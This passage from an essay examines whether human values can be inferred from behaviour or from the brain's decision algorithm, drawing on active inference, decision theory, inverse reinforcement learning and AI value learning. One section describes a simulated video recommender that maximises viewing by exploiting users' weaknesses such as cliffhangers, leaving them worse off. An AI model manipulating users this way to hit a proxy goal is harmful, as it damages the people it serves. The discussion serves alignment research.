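Advocates of the second theory often describe its preferences as beliefs. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) calls preferences "simply outcomes that an agent or phenotype expects to encounter". This is wrong if "expects" has its ordinary meaning. Gershman gives the example of someone born into poverty, who may expect to lack basic goods but doesn't want to. The theory has to assume that evolution gave people a different sort of belief, in which bad states are improbable because ancestors who spent much time in them had fewer children.

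Junker and colleagues think the word "belief" is misleading here. In this literature it means any probability distribution, so it doesn't show whether a distribution has the direction of fit of a belief or a desire. For C, which holds the agent's preferences, that depends on how the agent uses it. In the standard models, the agent stores what it expects to observe in each state in one table and how its actions change its state in another, and experience updates both. The agent uses C, a third table, to rank its options, and this experience doesn't change it.

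Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue and explores a place where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue wherever it goes but still prefers red, so it has something that works like a belief and something else that works like a desire. Ryan Smith and colleagues had similarly argued in *Synthese* in 2022 that some terms in these models play the role that people ordinarily give to desires, whatever modellers call them.

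Junker and colleagues argue that this leaves predictive processing with a choice between simplicity and scope. A theory with only predictions is simpler, but it has trouble explaining cases like the contaminated water. Adding a separate C lets the theory explain more, but it then divides the mind in much the same way as reinforcement learning does.

Some recent work accepts the second option. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about assessing agency in AI systems, presents the separation of beliefs from preferences as a feature of the framework. It attributes an agent's apparently irrational behaviour to wrong beliefs or unusual preferences, since the decision rule stays the same. *Predictive processing* (2025), a short commentary Friston co-wrote with van Lieshout, Zhang and colleagues, divides expected free energy into two kinds of "value", one from learning and one from getting what the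 agent wants.

Friston's defence of the wider principle is compatible with this. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a response to a 2025 book by Michael Kirchhoff, he argues that inference is an exact description of brain activity at a suitable scale. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. That is enough to predict the moon's path, but someone who wants to land there has to know where the craters are. Anyone looking for a person's desires also needs the kind of detail that the simpler description leaves out. Yon and colleagues point out that the same principle covers bacteria and birch trees, so the fact that it also covers people can't show how a human brain stores desires.

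### Changing the preferences alone

Whether to call C a set of desires or a set of prior beliefs is mostly a question of wording, since the numbers and Harold's choice of lunch are the same either way. Whether someone could change C without changing what the agent expects to happen is a substantive question.

A change in preferences usually changes what an agent expects itself to do. If Harold stops liking Lebanese food, he no longer expects to eat it today, but he still expects that he would find it if he walked north. The test should therefore be about what he expects to follow from each action, which is what P contains.

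Standard versions of the second theory pass, because modellers choose C separately from the tables the agent learns. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) warns that C usually differs from the outcomes the model predicts, even though researchers often write both as P(*o*). *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes a related simulation of outcome devaluation. Agents learned to go to the left exit of a maze, and the experimenters then switched their goal to the right exit. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training changed their behaviour immediately, while those with more training were more habitual, as in the classic experiments with rats.

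Preferences that are separate from an agent's predictions can still affect what it learns. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) gave simulated agents different preferences in the same small grid world. Agents with intermediate goals performed best, but they learned less about how the world worked because they explored less of it. Changing the preferences didn't change the agents' existing predictions, but it did change the experience they later learned from.

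The first theory fails the test, at least if we read it literally, because we would have to change what the woman in the dark room predicts about her own stomach to make her want something other than food.

Some versions of the second theory fail too. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues described an agent that learns its preferences by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues imagine it in an Italian village, at first ordering at random from the only menu. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to prefer spaghetti and orders it more, until it eats nothing else. When Sajid's simulated agents met obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to seek out obstacles. C is a separate table here, but it is learned from the same evidence as the agent's expectations, so the agent will tend to like whatever it is used to. This can't be how people get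 all their preferences, since one bite can be enough to put someone off a dish.

The salt experiment is better evidence about real brains. The rats' aversion to the lever turned into attraction, although they still expected it to bring salt. A supporter of the first theory could say that the rats had always stubbornly predicted a normal sodium level, and that salt could now make that prediction true. But to detect a shortage, a brain has to distinguish the sodium level it senses from the level it stubbornly predicts. The stubborn prediction would then serve as an evaluation, and premise 2 could hold even if the brain contained nothing but predictions. To learn what the rat wanted, a scientist would have to find out which of its predictions change in response to evidence and which make it act.

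## Inferring values from behaviour alone

According to premise 4, someone who knows how a person decides can work out what she wants. Outside a laboratory, an observer has to infer her desires from her behaviour, because he can't record her neurons. He may fail even if she is perfectly rational and he knows that she is, since the same choices can come from different combinations of beliefs and desires.

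### Bets on the weather

Suppose a woman's bets show that a pound paid if it rains is worth twice as much to her as a pound paid if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather are equally likely but have more use for money in the rain, when she needs a taxi home. Or money may be worth the same to her in any weather, and she thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather.

| | Chance of rain | Value of a pound in rain | Value of a pound in dry weather | Expected value of a pound if it rains | Expected value of a pound if it stays dry |
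|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She needs money more in rain | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| She expects rain | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Larger stakes just multiply the last two columns, so no bet on the weather can tell the explanations apart.

Economists call a person's utility *state-dependent* if the worth of a prize depends on the state of the world in which she gets it. From her bets, an observer can infer only the product of how likely she thinks each state is and how much the prize is worth to her there. The same bets therefore fit a higher probability with a lower worth, or the reverse, as long as her probabilities add up to 1. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from her choices, got a unique set of probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Here that assumption implies that she expects rain, but her bets don't show that the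 assumption is true.

Watching her react to news may not help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. If she started with a 1/2 probability of rain, she now gives it 1/4, and the bets on rain and dry weather are worth 0.5 and 0.75 to her. If she started with 2/3, she now gives rain 2/5, and the bets are worth 0.6 and 0.9. Either way, she now values the bet on dry weather one and a half times as much as the bet on rain.

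The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Suppose a friend knows that the real chance of rain is 40 per cent and can place one of two bets for her, one that pays a pound if it rains and one that pays a pound if it stays dry. If a pound is worth 2 to her in the rain and 1 in dry weather, the rain bet is better for her, with an expected value of 0.8 against 0.6. If a pound is worth 1.5 to her in any weather, the dry bet is better, at 0.9 against 0.6.

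In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a person has preferences between propositions, such as "it rains", and each proposition has both a probability and a value. Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that even a complete and consistent ranking of propositions usually fits many combinations of the two. If we set the value of the world as she expects it to 0, we can replace her probabilities P and values U with

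P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + *c*U(X)) and U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + *c*U(X))

without changing the ranking, for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *c*U(X) positive. With *c* at 1/3, a person who gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values rain at 1 and dry weather at −1 becomes a person who gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values them at 0.75 and −1.5. The probabilities are unique only if her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

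### When the observer knows what she believes

Economists who estimate preferences from real choices run into the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of computer scientists. Suppose a person chooses between two options in each of ten situations. Someone who watches her long enough learns how often she takes the first option in each situation, which gives ten numbers. But by Rawat and Rust's formula, her preferences, beliefs and patience together contain 211 unknown numbers.

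Researchers therefore have to assume part of what they would like to learn. Many assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual odds. Others assume the desires and infer the beliefs. In one example that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players value winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0, then used the directions of their serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances.

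Even if we know all of a rational agent's beliefs, we still can't work out its rewards from its behaviour. The rat at the junction expects food worth 8.8 after a left turn and 5.2 after a right turn. Suppose it also enjoys turning left, which adds 3, but dislikes the left room, which takes 3 off the value of any meal there. A left turn is then worth 3 + (8.8 − 3) = 8.8, so the rat behaves exactly like one that cares only about food.

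An experimenter can tell these rats apart by rerouting the corridors so that each turn leads to the other room. A rat that cares only about food will turn right, for 8.8 instead of 5.2. The rat that enjoys turning left will still turn left, because left is now worth 3 + 5.2 = 8.2 and right is worth 5.8. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine its rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. But the experimenter needs to know that the rat has noticed the change, because a rat that wants only food will also keep turning left if it hasn't.

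### When she may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* drops the assumption of rationality but otherwise simplifies the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her further would teach him nothing. He only has to split her policy π into a reward function R and a decision procedure p, with p(R) = π.

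Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, we can choose a decision procedure that ignores R and always produces π. Harold's lunchtime walks, for example, are compatible with a wish to starve. Rerouting the corridors can't help this observer, who already knows what Harold would do in any maze.

Someone who wants to help her then can't be sure of doing well. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if a helper can't rule out any reward function, whatever he does will fall short of the best result under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

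This isn't very surprising, since the observer has assumed nothing about how people decide. Armstrong and Mindermann also explain why the observer can't solve the problem by preferring the simplest account, which is how scientists usually choose among theories that fit their data. They measure an account's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

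Three absurd accounts of Harold turn out to be about as simple as any account that fits his behaviour:

- Harold wants nothing, and his decision procedure is just a description of what he does.
- Harold wants only to do whatever he is about to do, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Harold hates whatever he is about to do, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

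Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns the shortest program that produces a fitting account into a program for Harold's policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the three absurd accounts. So each absurd account has a program not much longer than the shortest one.

The idea that Harold wants to do whatever he does has a close parallel in econometrics. Rawat and Rust point out that if we set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often a person takes it, the reward function fits her behaviour perfectly. Her behaviour even counts as optimal in a model that allows for some randomness. But such a reward function can badly mispredict what she would do if her circumstances changed.

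### Reversing the person

An observer could reject those accounts because they are silly. The next result is harder to get around, because it starts from whichever account he thinks is right. For any decision procedure p, let −p be the procedure that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If an account of someone's desires and how she pursues them fits her behaviour, an account that reverses both will fit equally well. The reversed account is also almost as simple, since a program expressing it needs only two extra minus signs.

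Suppose the right account is that Harold likes lunch and usually finds it, but went to the wrong lot today because his information was out of date. In the reversed account, Harold hates lunch but is so bad at avoiding it that he eats almost every day, and he only missed it today by luck. A helper who accepted the reversed account would try to stop him from eating.

### What is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, and that the absurd and reversed accounts fit. Their proofs about simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the extra instructions are short. They need this condition because the length of a program depends on the language, and in a contrived language the right account of Harold could have the one-character name "0". They give good but informal reasons to think that ordinary languages qualify, since negating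 a function or searching for the largest number in a list takes only a few lines.

They also conjecture that any account of a human that people would find reasonable is clearly more complex than the absurd ones. They offer three arguments for this but no proof, which would be hard to give without first defining "reasonable".

Human biases are intricate, which is one argument that a reasonable account of a person needs more information than her policy does. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of a person has to specify how large such effects are. But her policy already includes what she would pay in every case, so these effects don't show that the account needs more information.

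Their second argument fills this gap. To go from the policy to a reasonable account, someone has to judge which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about what is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The account would therefore contain information about whoever made the judgement. This seems right, although it may show only that several reasonable accounts exist, some of which could be short.

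Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, though they admit this is weak evidence. If the brain turned out to choose by one simple planning algorithm, that would be a reason to doubt the conjecture.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, treats the matter as more settled. It cites the earlier paper as showing that a person's values and irrationalities are together "strictly more complex than human policy". But the inequality it gives is about an observer's uncertainty. It holds whenever the observer knows the policy but is unsure which account of the person's values and irrationalities is right, and it doesn't tell us how long the shortest reasonable account is.

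The main negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, an observer who prefers simple accounts will prefer an absurd one to the right one. If it is false, the right account may be as simple as the absurd ones, but the observer still can't use simplicity to tell it from them or from its own reverse.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that absurd accounts still do well. Requiring the reward function and the decision procedure to be about equally complex would rule out all three absurd accounts of Harold, but it would still allow another in which he wants nothing in one group of situations and wants whatever he does in all the others.

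People nevertheless judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is Davidson's principle that people are mostly reasonable, which is enough to rule out the interpretation that Harold eats by accident every day.

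### Assuming particular mistakes

One way to make progress is to assume that people make only certain kinds of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias towards immediate reward that can lead someone to abandon her own plan. In its simplest form, a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a larger *k* means more impatience.

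Suppose *k* is 1. A woman is five steps from a vegetarian café, which is worth 10 to her, and she will pass a doughnut shop, worth 6, after three steps. At the start, the café counts for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the doughnuts for 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts count for the full 6 and the café, now two steps away, counts for 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

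Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm three walks by one person. She ended up at a doughnut shop twice and, after a detour, at the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without the bias concluded that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random. When 50 people saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that people generally make the same inference.

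Their other experiments support the approach better. In one, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café rated explanations of a new walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she had given in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people who knew nothing about the walker wrote their own explanations. Many suggested that she had a false belief, for example that she had set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three best explanations of each walk.

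The walker is imaginary, so human judgement is the only standard of correctness. The results therefore show that the algorithm makes assumptions much like people's, but not that those assumptions are true.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine instead treated a person's mistakes as sensible actions given a wrong idea of how the world works. A driver who keeps oversteering a hired car, for instance, may think the wheel is less sensitive than it is. Their method infers this mistaken world model from tasks in which the person's goal is known, then uses it to infer her goals in other tasks. This suits errors like Harold's trip to the empty lot, but it would give wrong results for someone who knows how the world works and acts out of habit.

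### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to let a neural network learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in small grid worlds. Each world had seven squares with good or bad rewards. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, biased towards immediate reward, or overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them. Each type also had a version that chose with some randomness.

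The researchers tried two ways of learning how these people planned. In one, the network first saw 7,000 examples in which it knew what the person wanted, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it never saw the rewards, but it started out imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted its idea of the planning and of the rewards together. For comparison, they also used networks that simply assumed perfect or noisy planning, and an exact planning algorithm in place of a network. They scored each method by how well someone would do by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible result:

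| Method | Average over all simulated people | People who planned perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network that assumes noisy planning | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| The same network without that starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact algorithm that assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9 | 98.1 |

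Both ways of learning people's mistakes did better on average than assuming the wrong kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because the network was an inaccurate planner. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it scored about 10 points lower than the exact algorithm, and they concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the mistakes. Their averages are more encouraging, because the exact algorithm scored only 71.9 across all the simulated people, well below both learning methods. It must have done badly with some of those who didn't plan perfectly.

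We might expect the score of 2.6 from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. Without any indication that people are roughly rational, the network could fit their behaviour with almost any rewards. It needed either examples of what people wanted or a starting assumption that they were good at getting it. Even the successful versions assumed that a person plans the same way in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. The experiments also did not test any real people.

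### What a wrong model of the person can do

*Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes how an algorithm can infer the wrong values if it is wrong about what a person can do, what she knows or how far ahead she plans. In one example, similar to Harold's trip to the empty lot, someone walks to a café that has already closed. In another, someone keeps forgetting her password, and the algorithm may infer that she wants to keep resetting it.

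Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the mind. Suppose a video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. An algorithm that treats the pilot's blow as a choice will count it as evidence of the pilot's values, but the video can't show whether the pilot chose to hit back.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated how an algorithm infers someone's preferences when its model of procrastination is wrong. In their example, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days of delay, an algorithm that assumed rationality with some noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the algorithm treated her behaviour as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where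 it had started. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

More data doesn't always correct such errors. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An algorithm that models her as enjoying boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An algorithm that identifies her goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily do worse. A researcher who keeps whichever algorithm predicts best would then keep the one that is badly wrong about what she wants.

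A person who works towards a goal does it differently from a person who enjoys the work, so we might expect the right theory to predict behaviour better once the predictions are detailed enough. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not guaranteed. They point out that for a long time, programs that treated language as a simple chain of words predicted the next word in a text better than programs based on what linguists knew about grammar.

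### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that the model of a person's mistakes is the most important part of inferring values from behaviour. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of experiences. He thought nobody knew how even this observer could find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants.

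His reasoning starts from the purpose of inferring values. If an AI system only has to do a task as well as a human expert, it can imitate her, and more accurate predictions of her behaviour help. But a perfect prediction includes her mistakes. To do better than she does, the system has to separate those mistakes from the rest of her behaviour, which a model of her mistakes lets it do. More accurate predictions don't help with this, because the table of her behaviour doesn't mark which entries are mistakes.

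Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos for a user each day, with the sole aim of getting the user to watch to the end. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences, but also if it exploited weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that knew both the preferences and the weaknesses could predict the users perfectly well, and they finished about 77 per cent of the videos it chose. But watching them left users worse off on average, with a score of about −2.4, where 0 represented doing something else. When a system chose only by their preferences, users finished about 46 per cent of the videos and had an average score of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong could compare the two systems in this way only because they had decided in advance which features were preferences and which were weaknesses.

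Christiano also doubts that researchers could write down a good model of human mistakes. Most existing models add random noise to rational choice, but he thinks human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most principled account of what the brain is optimising might therefore be reproductive success, not the values we want to infer. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

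Asking the person what she wants gives the observer no new data, because her answers are behaviour too and the table already contains them. To learn from them, he has to assume that people's statements about their wants are usually sincere and accurate. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say he needs. It is modest, and probably a good one for questions about lunch, but it is weaker where people misunderstand themselves, as with the smoker who invents a reason for reaching for a cigarette.

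Christiano accepts that the argument has less force for narrow tasks. People driving from one place to another are close enough to rational for a simple model of their errors to work. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano doubts that the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company, where there is no simple account of what a mistake is.

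### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the necessary assumptions more explicit but still depends on them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone leaves rewards underdetermined, and warns that inferences can be very fragile when the model of the person is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where researchers know the rewards or can label them, then training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This removes the need to write down a theory of human error, but someone still has to know what people wanted in the training tasks. That is easy when the task is to reach a marked square and much harder when it is to choose a career. A system trained on the first kind of task may not have learned the mistakes that people make about careers.

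Mathematical results can be reassuring when the model is only slightly wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who always acts as if her reward function were slightly different from her true one. One such case is an expert whose choices are more random, or less random, than the observer thinks, which has the same effect as multiplying all her rewards by a constant. Her shortfall from the best result grows with the square of the mismatch between the two reward functions, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. But the result assumes that some similar reward function explains what she does in every environment, which may not be true of a person who sets out for the café and ends up with doughnuts.

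An observer may also not need a unique answer. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that some predictions about what people would do in new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. A cautious helper could similarly act only where all the plausible accounts of a person agree about what is good for her. But the reversed account disagrees with the original about every pair of outcomes unless she is indifferent between them, so the helper would first have to assume that the reversed account is false.

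## What knowledge of the brain's decision algorithm would add

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone what a person wants and how she pursues it. Suppose neuroscientists showed that the planning hypothesis is true and worked out exactly how the brain searches, including how far ahead it looks and where it prunes. The observer would then know the decision procedure p and only have to find the reward function R. This would weaken some of the impossibility results much more than others.

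### Which results would weaken

The theorem that every reward function fits every policy would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to this observer, because it allows any decision procedure, including one that ignores rewards. If he knows that Harold predicts outcomes and picks the best, he can't explain Harold's trip to the food truck by saying that Harold wants to starve. The result about helpers would weaken too, because it assumes that the helper can't rule out any reward function.

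Knowing the algorithm would also rule out two of the three absurd accounts of Harold. A planner who wanted nothing would have no reason to keep going to the truck, and a planner who hated whatever he was about to do would do something else. The third account would remain possible, because a planner could want only to do whatever he is about to do. If every step Harold actually takes is worth 1 to him and every other step is worth 0, his best plan is to behave exactly as he does.

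Favoring simplicity still wouldn't rule out this account, which takes only a few more instructions than the right one, or the reversed account, in which Harold hates lunch and is bad at avoiding it. The reversed account may even be shorter if someone writes Harold's rewards down as penalties.

Knowing the brain's decision algorithm would remove much of the support for the conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is clearly more complex than the absurd ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* defends this conjecture partly by pointing to the long, unsuccessful search for a simple route from behaviour to values, and that search would now have partly succeeded. Human biases might also turn out to follow from a few shortcuts and a lot of false beliefs, just as pruning explains why people accept a loss in a short problem and avoid it in a longer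 one.

A critic on LessWrong had already argued that the case for the conjecture proves too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but they could instead propose a universe that starts out empty and has a single law listing everything that will ever happen. That proposal is absurd in the same way as an account of Harold in which he wants nothing, and it is only slightly more complex than the simplest account. Yet few people conclude that physicists can't find the real laws. A commenter replied that the universe probably does follow simple laws, but that he would be astonished if humans really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. If the planning hypothesis were true, this difference between people and physics would mostly disappear.

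Knowing the brain's decision algorithm would not end people's disagreements about rationality. *Occam's razor* cites research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. We might learn from a complete description of Harold's algorithm that he stops searching after a large loss, but not whether that is a mistake or a sensible way to save effort. The absurd accounts avoid this problem only by giving useless answers. In two of them Harold never makes a mistake, and in the third he makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

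### Finding desires in the mechanism

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the human brain would help without a way to identify the beliefs, preferences and biases in it. Armstrong answered by distinguishing three levels of knowledge. With black-box knowledge, an observer can predict everything a person will do. With white-box knowledge, the observer also knows the algorithm that produces this behavior. With structured white-box knowledge, the observer also knows what each part of the algorithm is for, and so can label one part "beliefs" and another "preferences".

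Armstrong argues that the brain's wiring alone doesn't determine which parts to label "beliefs" and which to label "preferences". Someone could swap the two labels in a diagram of the brain, or rename one of the parts "Tuna", without changing any of the arrows. He suggests adding assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

The planning hypothesis would allow a sharper test because it specifies what each part does. In the salt experiment, the evaluation of salt changed while the rats still expected the lever to bring it. A complementary experiment would change a prediction instead, by swapping the contents of the two rooms in the maze and letting the rat find out. On the planning hypothesis, whatever represents "left leads to cheese" should then change, but whatever represents the worth of cheese should not. If the rat wanted only to do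 whatever it was about to do, its evaluations would have to change too, since it now turns right. Recordings that showed no change in the evaluations would be strong evidence against this account, the only absurd one that knowledge of the algorithm had not ruled out.

Similar tests would be possible in people. Suppose a woman gives to charity in front of her friends but never checks whether the money does any good. She may care about the poor and be careless, or she may care about her reputation. Learning that her next gift will be anonymous changes how she expects her friends to react, but not how much she expects the gift to help the poor. If she chooses by planning and stops giving, she probably gave for her reputation. This would be harder to conclude without knowing that she plans, because she might give out of a habit triggered by having an audience.

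A commenter on Armstrong's post thought separating preferences from everything else would still be useful. For example, when two hockey teams change ends after the first period, someone who has described the players' aims separately from their skills only has to update which goal each team attacks. Armstrong replied that the division that best simplifies a description of behaviour probably isn't the one that isolates preferences. He may be right about brains in general, but if the planning hypothesis were true, the two divisions would probably be similar.

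Knowing the algorithm would still not be enough to recover one person's desires. Even if the woman who bets on the weather plans perfectly, an observer couldn't tell from her bets whether she expects rain or needs money more when it rains. The observer would have to read either her expectation or her need from her brain, or find a way to change one without the other. Premise 4, that someone who knew the algorithm could recover the desires, is therefore too strong unless "the algorithm" includes what a particular brain has stored.

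Better knowledge of how people choose would also be useful for training AI systems. Developers often do this by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours and inferring a reward function from the answers. This requires a model of how people arrive at their preferences, and a poor model risks a poor estimate of the reward function, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They studied whether researchers can influence people to express preferences in the way the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. This could work well when people are judging short sequences of moves, but it is less attractive for judgements about how to live, because a person's way of reaching a preference may be part of what she cares about.

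However good the evidence from the brain became, someone would still have to assume that the brain's ranking of outcomes shows what the person wants. A defender of the reversed account could accept every recording and intervention and still say that the ranking lists things Harold hates and that his brain is built to seek them out. No experiment could refute him, because he disagrees only about the label. *Occam's razor* presents its result as a case of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The assumption needed here is very modest, since almost everyone would agree that a planner wants what it plans to get. Premise 5, that what a person wants in this sense is what she values, is a much bigger assumption.

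### A parent at three in the morning

Suppose a mother gets up every night to feed her baby. She is cold and tired and doesn't enjoy it. A friend offers to pay for a night nurse who would do it just as well. The mother says no, and would still say no after thinking about it for a week. At least four things in her could count as her values, and they don't all favour the same choice.

| Candidate | What it favours | What a helper would do |
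|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | warmth and sleep | take over the feeds, or make them pleasant |
| Learned valuation | getting up, if she thinks of the hungry baby; staying in bed, if she thinks of the cold floor | depends on what she is thinking about |
| Goals represented in thought | a fed baby who goes back to sleep | take over the feeds |
| Judgements endorsed on reflection | feeding the baby herself | leave the feeds to her |

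Innate reward is the easiest of these to define and may be the easiest to find in a brain. But a helper who maximised it could give the mother a drug that made night feeds feel wonderful, or one that made her indifferent to them. De Font-Reaulx adds that researchers who infer "rewards" from choices usually find the total value a person gives an outcome, including everything she expects to follow from it, rather than innate reward.

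Learned valuation is closer to what motivates her, but it may not give a single answer. On Byrnes's account, her brain evaluates thoughts, and the same action can appear in both an appealing thought and an unappealing one. Her goals are more stable, but they include many things she wants only as a means to something else, and the goal she has in mind at three in the morning doesn't include who holds the bottle.

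Reflection gets this case right, but what people endorse can depend on how someone asks them, and they may endorse whatever makes them look good. A defender of premise 5 could reply that reflection is itself a kind of planning. When the mother considers the offer, she compares a future in which she fed her baby with one in which somebody else did, and she rates the first more highly. Her reward function would then have to cover what kind of parent she is, as well as milk and sleep. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a scientist could not learn her values just by recording how she rates ordinary outcomes as she acts. He would also need to know how she rates herself and her ways of choosing, which she may never have considered before the friend made the offer.

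### Yudkowsky's objection

Muehlhauser's proposal to keep only the planning system's preferences is most attractive where the other systems plainly keep people from getting what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which young children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and get the tray they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule, and it would be a mistake to infer from this that they prefer two.

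Yudkowsky distrusted the proposal because it was so convenient. Keeping only the part with a coherent utility function would make his own project of extrapolating human volition far simpler, but he expected someone would then announce that love and friendship "were actually in the other two".

A mother may get out of bed before she has planned anything, because her baby's cry pulls her towards it. The comfort she takes in an old friend's company may be a cached value built up over thousands of pleasant evenings. An AI that ignored both influences might conclude that she cares little about either person.

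If Byrnes is right about how desires form, the objection is weaker. He argues that innate rewards train the desires that guide planning, so a love that began as a reflex could by now also be one of her goals, in which case discarding the reflex wouldn't discard the love.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made a related point that I find harder to answer, and it applies even if the planning system includes love. Natural selection acted only on the combined output of all the systems. If a reflex already sends parents running to a crying baby, their planning systems could underrate the baby's comfort without harming the baby. A scientist who read only the planning system would find that the mother values her child's comfort but would underestimate how much.

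Muehlhauser offered the idea tentatively, as what he thought "at a glance", and said it was too early to know whether the neuroscience would be useful for Yudkowsky's project. He also expected to accept the planning system's preferences only "upon reflection", so the system's authority comes from his endorsement and not from its coherence. Reflection could just as well lead someone to endorse a reflex, such as the one that gets a mother out of bed.

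### Values as learned concepts

Sotala and Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, both look for values in what a person has learned rather than in a separate store of rewards. For Sotala, a value is a concept that covers situations in which a person was rewarded and that she now values for its own sake. He suggests that the brain records the concept's worth at least partly as *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of thinking about something.

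Affect behaves like a learned evaluation in some ways. It depends on a person's state, and it spreads from one thing to whatever leads to that thing. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then start to dread any occasion when a friend might suggest one. The value of food in the maze spread back to the junction in a similar way.

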